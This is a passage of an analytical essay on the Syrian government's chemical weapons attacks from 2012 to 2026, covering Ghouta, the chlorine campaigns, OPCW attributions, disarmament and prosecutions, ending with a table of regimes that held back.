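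### An ambiguous warning

On 20 August 2012, four weeks after the Syrian statement, President Barack Obama told reporters that Syria would cross a "red line" for the United States if it moved or used "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. He would then reconsider his position, he said, in remarks reproduced by the Atlantic Council. He did not say how he would respond, and "a whole bunch" left it unclear whether a small attack would count.

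Reports of small attacks multiplied the following spring. France told the UN it had evidence of sarin in Jobar, on the edge of Damascus, in mid-April and in the northern town of Saraqeb on 29 April. When a reporter asked Obama on 30 April whether proof of use would mean military action, he said he would have to "rethink the range of options". The Los Angeles Times' *Obama's 'red line' on Syria grows softer* (2013) took this as a retreat.

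The United States eventually responded. On 13 June the White House published a firmer assessment, *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes*, which also complained that Syria was refusing to let the UN investigate every credible allegation. A congressional official told The Washington Times (2013) that the evidence had persuaded the administration to approve a covert plan to send small arms to the rebels. Other officials told the newspaper that the earlier attacks had not prompted a stronger response because the government had debated who was responsible and there had been little public outcry.

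### Whether the small attacks were a test

The sequence of events is consistent with Assad having used a little sarin as a test, seen little response, and then used a lot. By August 2013 the British Joint Intelligence Committee had counted 14 lethal chemical attacks by the government since 2012 and suspected others (*Syria*, 2013). Schneider and Lütkefend put roughly 90% of their 336 confirmed attacks after Ghouta, which leaves about 30 up to that point. They accept less evidence for each incident than the British did. Britain never published the details of its 14 cases, a weakness that The Irish Times pointed out at the time in *British report on attack is informed speculation*.

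The evidence for a deliberate test is weaker. No Syrian document or witness in these sources describes one, and the attacks seem to have had other purposes. In the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), American intelligence agencies judged that the Syrian government used chemical weapons mainly to break stalemates in places it was struggling to seize or hold. French intelligence thought the aim was to terrorise people, according to the NZ Herald. The British committee believed that Assad had probably delegated permission for such attacks to senior commanders, which would be hard to reconcile with a deliberate test of the American president.

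More likely, the government kept its attacks small to avoid a reaction, and learned from the weak reaction anyway. In the earlier arithmetic, each unpunished attack gave Assad reason to lower his estimate of *r*, the risk that punishment would remove him. This could have happened whether or not anyone in Damascus planned it. By the summer of 2013, the known consequence of using sarin was a shipment of rifles to people the United States was already inclined to help.

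### Five months of argument over access

On 19 March 2013 a toxic cloud killed soldiers and civilians at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, close to an army position. The Syrian government blamed a rebel rocket and asked the UN Secretary-General for an impartial investigation. He set up the UN inquiry into Syria's chemical weapons within two days and chose a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead it.

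France and Britain asked the UN Secretary-General to add other incidents, including Homs. Syria wanted the inspectors to look only at Khan al-Asal, while the UN insisted on considering every credible allegation. An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks and then left. The two sides agreed terms only on 13 and 14 August, and the inspectors reached Damascus on the 18th.

The UN inspectors had no mandate to say who was responsible. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), which contain the mission's final report, give its purpose as establishing the facts about alleged chemical weapons use. The mission's authority came from a General Assembly resolution and from Security Council Resolution 620 of 1988. The specialists who went to Iran in 1984 had worked under the same limit. The inspectors could not enter without Syria's consent,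 and the limit probably made the mission easier for Damascus and Moscow to accept, since both blamed the rebels.

Governments reported 16 incidents to the UN. The mission investigated seven of them and considered its information on the others too weak. The table shows those seven and Homs. The pressure ratings are judgements under the definition used here and do not come from the UN.

| Incident | Pressure on Damascus | Reported victims | UN mission's finding |
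|---|---|---|---|
| Homs, 23 December 2012 | High | Civilians | Too little credible information to investigate |
| Khan al-Asal, 19 March 2013 | Medium | Soldiers and civilians | Credible information supporting the allegation |
| Sheikh Maqsoud, Aleppo, 13 April 2013 | Medium | 21 people, one of whom died | No conclusion |
| Saraqeb, 29 April 2013 | Medium | A family, one of whom died | Evidence suggesting small-scale use |
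| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Medium | Hundreds of dead, mostly civilians | Clear and convincing evidence of sarin |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August 2013 | Medium | Soldiers | Not corroborated |
| Jobar, 24 August 2013 | Medium | Soldiers | Probable small-scale use |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August 2013 | Medium | Soldiers | Evidence suggesting small-scale use |

One of the other eight allegations dates from October 2012, when pressure was high, and the remaining seven date from March to May 2013, when pressure was medium.

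### What the inspectors found in Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit three rebel-held towns: Zamalka and Ein Tarma in Eastern Ghouta, and Moadamiyah on the other side of the capital. Government forces had been besieging Eastern Ghouta since April and began a ground assault there at about six that morning.

Sellström's team was already in Damascus, preparing to investigate the spring incidents. The Secretary-General redirected it to Ghouta, and on 25 August the government agreed to let it in. A ceasefire held for five hours a day over four days while the inspectors worked. They spent two hours in Moadamiyah, where a sniper fired on their convoy, and five and a half hours in the eastern towns.

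The United Nations (2013) published its report on 16 September. Its inspectors had interviewed more than 50 survivors, health workers and rescuers, and collected 30 samples from rocket impact sites and the ground nearby. Laboratories found sarin or related chemicals in most of the samples. The team's doctors examined 36 survivors with signs of poisoning and took samples from 34, almost all of whom tested positive for sarin. The inspectors had deliberately looked for severe cases, so the results do not show what share of the population was exposed, but they leave little doubt that the agent was sarin.

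The Secretary-General called the Ghouta attack a war crime and a grave violation of the Geneva Protocol, but did not say who was responsible. By citing the Protocol, he also treated it as applying to civil wars, a point lawyers still disputed.

The three later incidents are harder to interpret. A week after Ghouta, Syria reported that its soldiers had inhaled poison gas on 22, 24 and 25 August, and asked the inspectors to investigate. Blood that Syrian doctors said they had taken from soldiers after the second and third incidents contained traces of sarin, and DNA tests confirmed that the blood came from those men. One of the inspectors' own samples from the second incident was also positive. Some soldiers had probably been exposed to sarin, which is hard to reconcile with the American and British view that no rebel group had used chemical weapons. But the inspectors could not connect the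 men's injuries to a particular weapon or place, and did not say who had released the gas.

### The case against the government

The White House published an assessment on 30 August that blamed the Syrian government with "high confidence". It described intelligence that chemical weapons personnel had worked near a sarin mixing site in the three days before the attack, and satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of gas. The Americans had also intercepted communications involving a senior official who confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried that UN inspectors would find evidence.

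The British committee argued mainly by elimination. It judged that the opposition could not have carried out an attack of this size, that the videos would be very difficult to fake, and that there was no plausible alternative to government responsibility. The French government's *Syria/Syrian chemical programme* (2013) also blamed Assad's forces. The three conclusions are less independent than they look, because the allies exchanged intelligence and published only part of what they had. The Trench asked why the United States had not warned anyone if it had watched the preparations for three days. Analysts may have recognised only afterwards what they had seen.

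The physical evidence is more persuasive because outsiders could check it. Schneider and Lütkefend note that government forces fired rockets of the same unusual design before and after Ghouta. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative, the UN's samples contained a chemical that nobody had previously associated with sarin and that Syria later declared as part of its weapons programme. A separate UN commission found that the sarin from Ghouta and Khan al-Asal shared distinctive features.

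This last finding makes the Khan al-Asal attack harder to explain, because many of the victims were on the government's side. Either the army hit its own people by mistake or somebody else had obtained government sarin, and the evidence here does not settle which.

Syria claimed that the Ghouta attack was either faked or carried out by rebels, and Russia called it an "opposition provocation". In April 2014 the American journalist Seymour Hersh made a more specific case, suggesting that a British laboratory had tested sarin from the attack and found that it matched no known batch from Syria's arsenal (CBW Events, 2014). Hersh relied on an unnamed former official, and the sample had supposedly reached Britain through Russian intelligence. The UN's samples, which had a documented chain of custody, supported the opposite conclusion.

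Critics found an error, or at least an overconfident claim, in the early case against the government. Some analysts first traced the rockets to Mount Qasioun, a government stronghold more than nine kilometres from Eastern Ghouta. Later studies put their range at about two kilometres, and Sellström agreed. The rockets must then have come from much closer, where the government held some positions and fought over others. This weakens the American map of the attack but not the evidence from the rockets and the sarin. The evidence as a whole makes government responsibility very likely.

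### How many people died

The highest published death toll is about five times the lowest. Besides the three Western governments, the main sources are the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and two Syrian monitoring groups, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Violations Documentation Center. The Open Society Justice Initiative has compiled their figures.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
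|---|---|---|
| French government | At least 281, perhaps about 1,500 | Confirmed deaths, then an estimate from a model of the attack |
| Joint Intelligence Committee | At least 350 | A minimum |
| Médecins Sans Frontières | 355 | Patients at three hospitals it supported |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | At least 502 | Confirmed deaths |
| Violations Documentation Center | 818 | Documented deaths, 802 of them civilians |
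| The White House | 1,429 | A preliminary estimate that includes 426 children |

The estimates differ mostly because the sources counted different things. The hospital figure leaves out everyone who died at home or in the street, and the British minimum is so close to that figure that it may be based on the same patients. The American total is oddly exact for a preliminary estimate, and the White House did not explain how it was reached. The true number was probably at least 800 and may have been well over 1,000.

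### Why the government attacked then

The British committee had high confidence in all its findings except those on motive. It saw no obvious political or military reason for a larger attack at that moment, especially with UN inspectors in the city.

The explanation closest to the survival theory is that rebels threatened the capital. The White House noted that they were using the suburbs as a base for attacks inside Damascus. However, they had been there for nine months, and by August the government was besieging them. Assad's position was far from secure, but it was better than in December.

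The Americans put more weight on a stalled offensive. The government had tried to clear dozens of Damascus neighbourhoods with nearly every conventional weapon it had, and failed. The White House thought frustration over this "may have contributed" to the decision. The ground assault within hours of the attack and the heavy shelling over the next few days fit this explanation well. The French similarly distinguished this attack from the earlier ones and considered it tactical. A stalled offensive would explain Ghouta even if Assad felt fairly safe, because a government can want to finish a siege without fearing its own fall.

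Neither a threatened capital nor a stalled offensive explains why the attack was so much deadlier than the earlier ones. Perhaps the commanders intended another limited attack but misjudged the dose and killed many more people than they expected. This would explain why they took such a risk with inspectors nearby, and why, by the American account, chemical weapons personnel received an order to stop that afternoon. But the planners must have intended a bigger attack than the one at Saraqeb, even if they did not foresee hundreds of deaths. One of the Syrian groups behind the German complaint counted 13 chemical rockets in Eastern Ghouta alone, and others hit Moadamiyah hours later.

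A local commander acting alone is even less plausible. He would have needed sarin, specialist troops, launch sites on two sides of the capital and a ground force ready to advance. A local decision could explain at most a detail, such as how many rockets one unit fired.

The best-supported explanation for the Ghouta attack is that the government's offensive had stalled despite its use of other weapons, and that it expected impunity because a year of small chemical attacks had brought few consequences. It may also have underestimated how many people would die and how quickly the videos would spread. The threat to the government's survival made Damascus worth a risk, but that threat had been greater in July 2012, when there is no documented case of the government using sarin.

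### Who could give the order

The Scientific Studies and Research Center, a defence ministry agency, ran Syria's chemical weapons programme. The White House described Assad as the programme's "ultimate decision maker" and said its staff were carefully vetted for loyalty. The French considered the chain of command highly centralised. According to The Trench's summary of their report, everyone in that chain and in the special chemical unit belonged to the Alawite minority, like Assad.

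This is consistent with the British view that Assad had delegated permission to commanders, provided he let trusted officers carry out small attacks and kept decisions about larger ones for himself. The British committee believed he did, judging that any deliberate change in "the scale and nature of use" would need his authorisation. On that reasoning, Assad approved the Ghouta attack unless the change of scale was an accident.

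An insider told Open Society Justice Initiative investigators that Assad authorised the attack and that his brother Maher, who in practice commanded the army's 4th Division, then ordered it. If true, this would settle who was responsible, but it is an allegation from an unnamed witness in a complaint that asks prosecutors to investigate. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. By that standard, they could not charge the officers below Assad on the basis of a chain-of-command diagram alone.

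### Disarmament under threat

For about two weeks an American attack on Syria looked likely. Britain dropped out after its government lost a vote in Parliament on 29 August. Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, though he was not sure he would get it. In the second week of September, Syria said it was willing to surrender its chemical arsenal, and Obama postponed the strikes.

On 14 September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The treaty took effect for Syria on 14 October, the date some accounts give for its membership. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up the weapons by the middle of 2014. The resolution provided for measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions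 and force, if Syria did not comply or anyone in the country used chemical weapons again. The measures were not automatic, so Russia could still veto them.

On 16 October the UN and the OPCW set up a joint mission to supervise the work. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, the last declared chemical weapons materials were destroyed offshore on 18 August 2014. Syria had not declared everything, as the French Foreign Ministry's *National evaluation* later concluded, but it had given up most of an arsenal it had spent decades building.

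The Security Council had condemned Iraq's attacks for years without removing any of its chemical weapons. German (2014), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, attributes the different result in Syria to the Convention, backed by a state strong enough to threaten force credibly. Both seem necessary. Syria had ignored the Convention for twenty years before the threat gave Assad and his Russian allies a reason to make an offer. The Convention supplied inspectors, procedures and a respectable way for Assad to accept disarmament.

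The American threat of force failed to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, but it later led him to give up his declared stock. Obama's warnings in 2012 were vague, and events in the spring of 2013 gave Assad reason to doubt them. By September he faced American warships and a president who had publicly committed himself to strikes. Assad could also meet Obama's demand and stay in power, because it covered his chemical weapons and not his removal. By then he had Iran and Hezbollah to help him win the war without sarin. Giving up the declared stock weakened him militarily, but less than an American air campaign that might have led to the loss of Damascus.

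## Syria after it gave up its declared weapons, 2014–2018

In April 2014, seven months after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, its helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns in northern Hama province.

Rebels had launched an offensive that month to cut the M5, the highway from Damascus to Aleppo. Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 43 chlorine attacks over the next three months on towns and villages along the road. At least 17 of them hit the small town of Kafr Zeita and its surroundings. Residents told investigators there had been so many that they had lost track of the dates. One resident said the government gassed the town each time the rebels advanced near Hama city.

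The government was under moderate pressure, since the rebels threatened a main supply line but the army was holding together with Iranian help. The Hama attacks ended a lull that, according to *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020), followed the Ghouta attack. The threat of American air strikes probably explains some of that lull. When the government resumed chemical attacks, it chose an agent less likely to bring the threat back.

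### An agent Syria could lawfully keep

After 2014, any undeclared sarin that inspectors found in Syria would have been a violation, but they would have learned nothing from finding chlorine at a waterworks, which needs it to purify water. The ban on possession was therefore of little use against chlorine, and outsiders could prove a violation only after an attack.

Chlorine attacks were also harder to prove than sarin attacks. Breathing trouble has many causes in a town under bombardment, and doctors sometimes mistook the victims of ordinary bombs for gas casualties. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin. Medical workers and rescuers in opposition areas counted 188 deaths directly from it, though they treated more than 5,000 people for injuries. Most attacks killed few people or none, so foreign newspapers had little reason to report them.

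The Syrian government categorically denied using chemical weapons. It could point out that chlorine was easy to get, and *Francie vydala zatykač na syrského prezidenta Asada a jeho bratra*, a Novinky report in Czech on the later French arrest warrants, still noted that both sides might have used chlorine. The helicopters were much harder for the government to explain, because no rebel group flew any.

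The outside reaction in 2014 was weak. Dozens of chlorine attacks led only to an investigation, although the United States had come close to bombing Syria over one sarin attack the year before. Reporters published photographs of the remnants within weeks, and soil tests commissioned by The Telegraph found traces of chlorine. On 29 April the OPCW announced a fact-finding mission, but like the earlier UN missions to Iran and Syria, it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

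Schneider and Lütkefend think this response confirmed to Assad that the United States wanted to stay out of the war. They may be right, though they cite no Syrian official who said so. Foreign governments probably cared less about which agent was used than about the number of visible deaths. In April 2018 chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week later.

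### Counting the attacks

The fullest record of these attacks is a dataset that Schneider and Lütkefend built at the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. For their 2019 study they reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336. They graded each accepted report by the quality of its sources:

- "Credibly substantiated" required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones.
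- "Confirmed" required two highly reliable sources or three secondary ones.
- "Comprehensively confirmed" required a finding by a competent international body or three highly reliable independent sources.

Lütkefend and Schneider rejected the other 162 reports as implausible, unsupported or already dismissed by international investigators. By May 2020 they had accepted 349 of 519 reports, almost the same share. They had also lowered the grades of 14 incidents out of caution (Lütkefend and Schneider, *Methodology*, 2020).

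The 2019 study attributes about 98% of the accepted attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Lütkefend and Schneider sorted the incidents into a handful of patterns, mainly by the type of weapon, instead of establishing responsibility for each attack individually. In each pattern, they looked for a few well-documented cases in which they or an official body could establish responsibility, and extended the result to similar attacks. The method is reasonable, because the government used standard designs and often delivered them by air. But the attributions are not independent of each other. If the researchers had misread one of the larger patterns, dozens of attributions would be wrong.

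About 90% of the attacks in both versions of the dataset came after Ghouta, largely because that period was much longer. In the 2019 study, it lasted more than four and a half years, compared with eight months for the period before Ghouta. On the 2019 figures, attacks rose from roughly four a month before Ghouta to a little over five a month after it. Some of this increase may reflect better reporting, because foreign donors began to train and equip Syrian doctors and rescuers to recognise chemical attacks only after August 2013. Disarmament does not seem to have made chemical attacks rarer, but it did make them less deadly on average, since chlorine replaced sarin in nearly all of them.

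The count could be too low or too high. Chemical attacks that hurt nobody are less likely to leave records, and the researchers suspect that they missed repeated government attacks in areas held by the Islamic State in 2016 and 2017, where few people could report safely. They also cannot rule out that some reports of chlorine were mistaken. They relied heavily on medical charities, rescuers and monitoring groups in opposition areas, many of which had reason to blame the government. The researchers compared these accounts with each other and with UN and OPCW findings. When a report described several attacks too vaguely to tell them apart, they counted one.

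### Punishment behind the lines

Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the government used gas to punish civilians in rebel areas, much as it used sieges and barrel bombs. The government was short of soldiers and could not hold down a hostile population. By making life in rebel areas unbearable, it could drive people out or turn them against the fighters who had failed to protect them. By this argument, gas would help the regime survive even if it didn't stop any particular rebel advance.

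The best evidence comes from Idlib province in 2015. In late March a new rebel coalition took the provincial capital in four days, then advanced on the government positions along the highway between Aleppo and Latakia. Government lines repeatedly collapsed, and by June the army had almost abandoned the province. During these months government forces made 58 chlorine attacks, only three of them on places the two sides were fighting over. As the front moved away, government forces kept gassing the same sort of towns, and the average distance between a targeted town and the front grew from 1.25 settlements to 3.8.

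When the city of Jisr al-Shughour fell in late April, up to 150 government fighters were trapped in a hospital on its outskirts. Helicopters dropped chlorine on two villages five and six settlements behind the front, three times on one and four times on the other, rather than on the besiegers. This would have been a poor use of scarce helicopters if the gas had been meant to save those men or slow the rebels.

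The weapons' inaccuracy is a more ordinary explanation for part of this pattern. Schneider and Lütkefend themselves point out that it made them almost useless for supporting troops at close range, so a commander who wanted to avoid gassing his own men would have had to aim somewhere else. Some of the towns near the front were also staging grounds for rebel attacks. But neither point explains why the government repeatedly struck remote mountain villages that it had no prospect of retaking. Punishment fits those attacks better, though the argument rests on where the gas fell, because the researchers had no Syrian orders that stated a purpose.

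It is harder to show that the punishment worked. Rebel commanders told the researchers that failing to protect civilians had broken them more than any defeat at the front. In a survey of Syrian refugees, up to 71% of those from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence and loss would accept a compromise with the government, compared with 35% of those from untouched areas. These answers concern all kinds of violence, of which gas was a tiny part, and nobody can say how much the use of gas, rather than explosives alone, increased people's willingness to compromise.

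### Attacks under pressure and attacks while winning

Syria is a good test of whether chemical attacks fall when pressure eases, because Russia sent its air force to help Assad in September 2015. From then on, he had an outside power willing and able to rescue him. The pressure ratings below are again judgements.

| Campaign | Pressure on Damascus | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Hama, April–July 2014 | Medium | At least 43 with chlorine |
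| Idlib, March–June 2015 | High or close to it | 58 with chlorine |
| Eastern Aleppo, 2016 | Low for most of the year | A peak in chlorine attacks |
| Northern Hama, autumn 2016 | Medium | Chlorine at Kafr Zeita |
| Northern Hama and Khan Shaykhun, March–April 2017 | Medium at most | Sarin and chlorine |
| Eastern Ghouta, early 2018 | Low | 19 with chlorine, including Douma |
| Kbanah, May 2019 | Low | Chlorine |

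In Idlib, the government was losing territory fast and its units were breaking, which are two signs of existential pressure. The rating depends on whether the Aleppo–Latakia highway counts as a main supply line, which would add a third.

Military pressure probably made the government's chlorine attacks more frequent, which gives the survival explanation some support. The government carried out about 14 chlorine attacks a month in Hama in 2014 and Idlib in 2015, when rebels were advancing, and about six a month in Eastern Ghouta in early 2018, when it was winning. The comparison is rough, because the Ghouta pocket was much smaller than Idlib, and reporting from the Damascus area was less reliable than from the north, where witnesses could carry evidence into Turkey.

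Military pressure on the government cannot have been the only cause of the attacks, since they continued after it eased. In June 2016 the Syrian army, with Russian support, set out to encircle eastern Aleppo, the rebels' most important stronghold, and the government took it in December. Chlorine attacks reached one of their peaks during the battle, when the government was fighting to win the war rather than to avoid defeat. By then gas had become a routine part of its offensives, as it had for Iraq in 1988.

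### Kafr Zeita, October 2016

One attack from that autumn shows how both explanations can apply at once. On 29 August rebels began an offensive southwards towards Hama city to relieve their allies in Aleppo. According to the OPCW (2026), they wanted to draw government troops away from Aleppo and cut the only road still supplying government forces there. They came within 13 kilometres of Hama Airbase, from which the Syrian air force flew most of its missions in the area. Rebels hit the base and a nearby command post a total of 35 times in two months.

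On the evening of 1 October, a Syrian military helicopter dropped chlorine on a valley outside Kafr Zeita, a town the government had gassed repeatedly in 2014. The chlorine landed about 300 metres from a hospital in a cave. Investigators identified 35 people injured by the gas, which affected dozens more but killed nobody. At least two air strikes hit the hospital the next day, injuring several of its staff.

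The OPCW concluded that the attack was part of an effort to halt the advance on Hama. The advance threatened the supply road and put the Aleppo campaign in immediate danger, but not Assad's hold on power. Pressure on the government was moderate, because the front had barely moved since early September, Aleppo was almost surrounded, and Russian aircraft were bombing the rebels daily. The government regained the initiative within a week because rebel groups had started fighting each other and Russia was helping from the air. Nothing in the report indicates that the chlorine made a difference.

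The intended target is also unclear. Armed groups had bases in caves in the same valley, so the helicopter crew may have been aiming at fighters, at the hospital, or at anyone there. Assad's representatives had argued that gassing an open valley would have served no military purpose. That would count against the accusation only if the government used gas solely for military purposes, and the attacks in Idlib suggest that it had other purposes too.

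The OPCW obtained information that the Syrian high command, under Assad's authority, had by then delegated permission to use chlorine to commanders in the field. British intelligence had suspected a similar arrangement for small attacks in 2013. A ruler who saw each chemical attack as a dangerous gamble would want to approve it himself. Delegation let commanders use chlorine like any other weapon, when their own part of the war required it, so the timing of any single attack is weak evidence about Assad's fears. The investigators could not establish who gave the order on 1 October, but they found no sign of a rogue unit and noted that whoever delegates the decision also remains responsible.

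### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

Rebels launched another offensive towards Hama in March 2017. Government forces responded with chemical attacks on the nearby town of Ltamenah between 24 and 30 March, this time using sarin as well as chlorine. The National's *Syria detains Assad-era general over sarin gas attack that killed 1,500* (2026) reports that the attacks affected at least 106 people. On 4 April sarin hit the town of Khan Shaykhun, in the same region. Syrian and Russian aircraft then bombed hospitals that had just taken in the victims, according to Schneider and Lütkefend.

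The government's return to sarin is puzzling, because it had used chlorine for three years with almost no consequences for itself, and sarin was bound to attract attention. Perhaps it had come to expect that nobody would respond to sarin either. In 2013, too, many small attacks with few consequences had preceded a much larger one. The rebel offensive may explain the timing, but it hardly explains the choice of agent, since the government had survived greater danger in 2015 using chlorine.

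The attack on Douma is easier to explain. By early 2018 Eastern Ghouta was the last large rebel area near Damascus, and the government was capturing it town by town. Rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles of all kinds there, compared with the 19 chlorine attacks. Douma was the last town to hold out, and rebels there hoped that by fighting on they would get better terms from the Russians, who were negotiating for the government. On 7 April chlorine killed at least 43 people in the town. It surrendered the next day, and the Russian military counted 21,145 fighters and civilians leaving for the north.

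A member of the opposition's negotiating committee said that he and others felt renewed pressure to surrender, partly because they feared another attack and saw no sign that foreign governments would prevent one. Others said that memories of the 2013 sarin attack had made people dread gas out of proportion to its share of the bombardment. Douma would very probably have fallen anyway, since it was surrounded, hungry and crowded with people who had fled neighbouring towns. The attack there may have saved the government days or weeks of street fighting, but the government did not need that advantage to survive.

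### Who could assign blame

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted for it even though its ally, the Syrian government, might be found responsible. The mechanism attributed at least three chlorine attacks to the government, one in April 2014 and two in March 2015. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which expired on the 17th.

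In June 2018, seven months after the veto, governments got around it at a special session of the Convention's parties, where no member has a veto. The parties instructed the OPCW itself to identify those responsible for the attacks. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team has since reported on seven attacks and holds the Syrian government responsible for six: three at Ltamenah in March 2017, one at Saraqeb in February 2018, and one each at Douma and Kafr Zeita. It attributed the seventh, a mustard attack at Marea in 2015, to the Islamic State. The team's findings cover only a small fraction of the attacks in the Berlin dataset.

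The reports were also slow. The one on Douma came almost five years after the attack, and the one on Kafr Zeita more than nine. Even a commander in 2016 who foresaw such a report could reasonably have ignored the prospect.

Russia maintains that the findings are false. At a Security Council meeting in January 2026, its delegate accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses", according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The Kafr Zeita investigation is a reasonable test of that charge. Its investigators considered whether rebels had staged the attack with an old gas container, and commissioned laboratory tests and computer simulations that ruled this out. They also used 53 witness statements, and Syria's new government gave them access and documents that Assad had refused. That government has its own reasons to want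 Assad blamed, and the investigators never reached the valley. But the OPCW had held much of the physical evidence since 2017, long before Assad fell.

### Air strikes and a lost vote

Syria first faced a real penalty for a chemical attack in this war on 7 April 2017, when the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. It faced a second on 14 April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France bombed government sites in response to the attack on Douma.

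In early 2019, Schneider and Lütkefend concluded that the strikes had restored deterrence, because they knew of no sarin attack since 2017 and no chlorine attack since Douma. Their update the following year added an attack on 19 May 2019, when government forces fired chlorine at rebel positions near Kbanah, a village on a remote front in the north-west. The soldiers were attacking dug-in fighters, so this attack does not look like collective punishment either.

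Recorded chemical attacks clearly declined after the strikes of 2017 and 2018, even counting Kbanah. Within a year of the 2017 strike the government used chlorine again, at Saraqeb and in Eastern Ghouta, but there were no more recorded sarin attacks. After the 2018 strikes, chlorine attacks nearly stopped too. Some of this decline would probably have happened without the strikes, because the war was winding down and the government had fewer towns left to attack. That explanation is weaker for sarin, since the government kept fighting hard for a year after the first strike without using it.

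Neither round of strikes threatened to remove Assad, so in the earlier arithmetic they barely changed *r*. The strikes may have worked because he was winning. A ruler who expects to stay in power has to live with a damaged air force and an angry Russian ally, and he can usually take a rebel town without gas. Similar strikes might have had less effect in the spring of 2015, when he was losing a province. Schneider and Lütkefend think a single attack on the helicopter fleet in 2014 could have disrupted the whole campaign against civilians, which is possible, but nobody tried it.

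The diplomatic penalty came last, in 2021, when the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on its own people. No member had ever received this sanction before (AP, 2026). By then Assad had won back most of the country, so losing the vote probably did him little harm.

### What Assad had hidden

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new government began to let the OPCW see what he had concealed. He had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, some of them in areas where mines are still a danger.

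In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative said there were more than 70 and that the finds included ingredients for sarin. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* points out that the figure of 70 is Syria's own, though the OPCW has confirmed the discovery. In June Syria added a production facility and two storage sites to Assad's declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports that the munitions Syria had declared were empty. Russia and China praised Syria's progress in September, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*.

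Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under the 2013 agreement and gave them up. It is still unclear how much it kept. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with Assad's declaration since 2014, and 19 remained open in the autumn of 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in a November speech that a team had identified more suspected equipment that month.

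Why Assad kept these things is unknown. He may have wanted a reserve in case the war turned against him, which would support the survival explanation. He may also have kept them to deter Israel, or simply because he expected to get away with it. The answer could be in Syria's files. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* gives the Syrian foreign minister's figure for October. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes another minister giving the figure as 100,000 pages, which is probably less material. Written orders would be better evidence of motive than the location of the attacks, which researchers have had to rely on until now.

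### Prosecutions

Syria has detained 18 people, including senior officers, over the chemical weapons programme. Its representative to the OPCW announced the number in May 2026. The foreign minister repeated it in October and said the suspects faced proceedings before a specialised court. The government has not published most of their names or the charges against them.

Two arrests are better documented. In April the interior minister announced the detention of Adnan Abboud Halawa, a former brigadier general, and called him one of the officers most responsible for the Ghouta attack. In July the police arrested Colonel Ahmad Habib Ali. Shafaq News' *Damascus arrests ex-official linked to sarin production* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry accuses him of supervising the production of about 20 sarin bombs that government forces allegedly used between 2013 and 2017. Proof of this would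 show in detail how the government kept using sarin after promising to surrender its stock. The Media Line's *Syria Arrests Former Officer Accused of Overseeing Production of Sarin Bombs* reports that investigators had not yet referred his case to the courts when he was arrested.

Assad and his brother Maher are defendants in absentia in a trial that opened in Damascus in April. The opening session dealt with crimes against civilians in the city of Daraa during the 2011 uprising, before any chemical attack. In November 2023, French judges issued arrest warrants for both brothers and two generals over the Ghouta attack, and the complaint to German prosecutors also covers Khan Shaykhun. As of November 2026, none of these proceedings is known to have produced a verdict on a chemical attack.

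## Regimes that faced defeat and held back

Assad fell in December 2024 with undeclared chemical munitions still in Syria, but nobody has confirmed a chemical attack during the offensive that removed him. Other rulers have also lost wars, or come close, without using the chemical weapons they had. If existential pressure alone determined whether regimes used chemical weapons, those in equal danger with comparable weapons would make the same choice. The table lists the main cases, with pressure ratings that are again judgements.

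| Case | Pressure at its worst | Weapons in hand | Lethal chemical use | Confidence about the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, summer 1940 | Medium | A small stock of mustard | None | High |
| Germany, early 1945 | High | Thousands of tonnes, including nerve agent | None confirmed in those months | Moderate |
| Iran, 1987–1988 | Medium | A little mustard | Probably a few small attacks | Low |
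| Iraq, February 1991 | High | A large arsenal | None confirmed | Low, and disputed |
| Iraq, March 1991 | High | Whatever was within reach | Sarin | Moderate |
| Libya, 2011 | High | Some mustard, mostly not in munitions | None confirmed | Low |
| Syria, late 2024 | High | Hidden munitions of doubtful use | None confirmed | Low |

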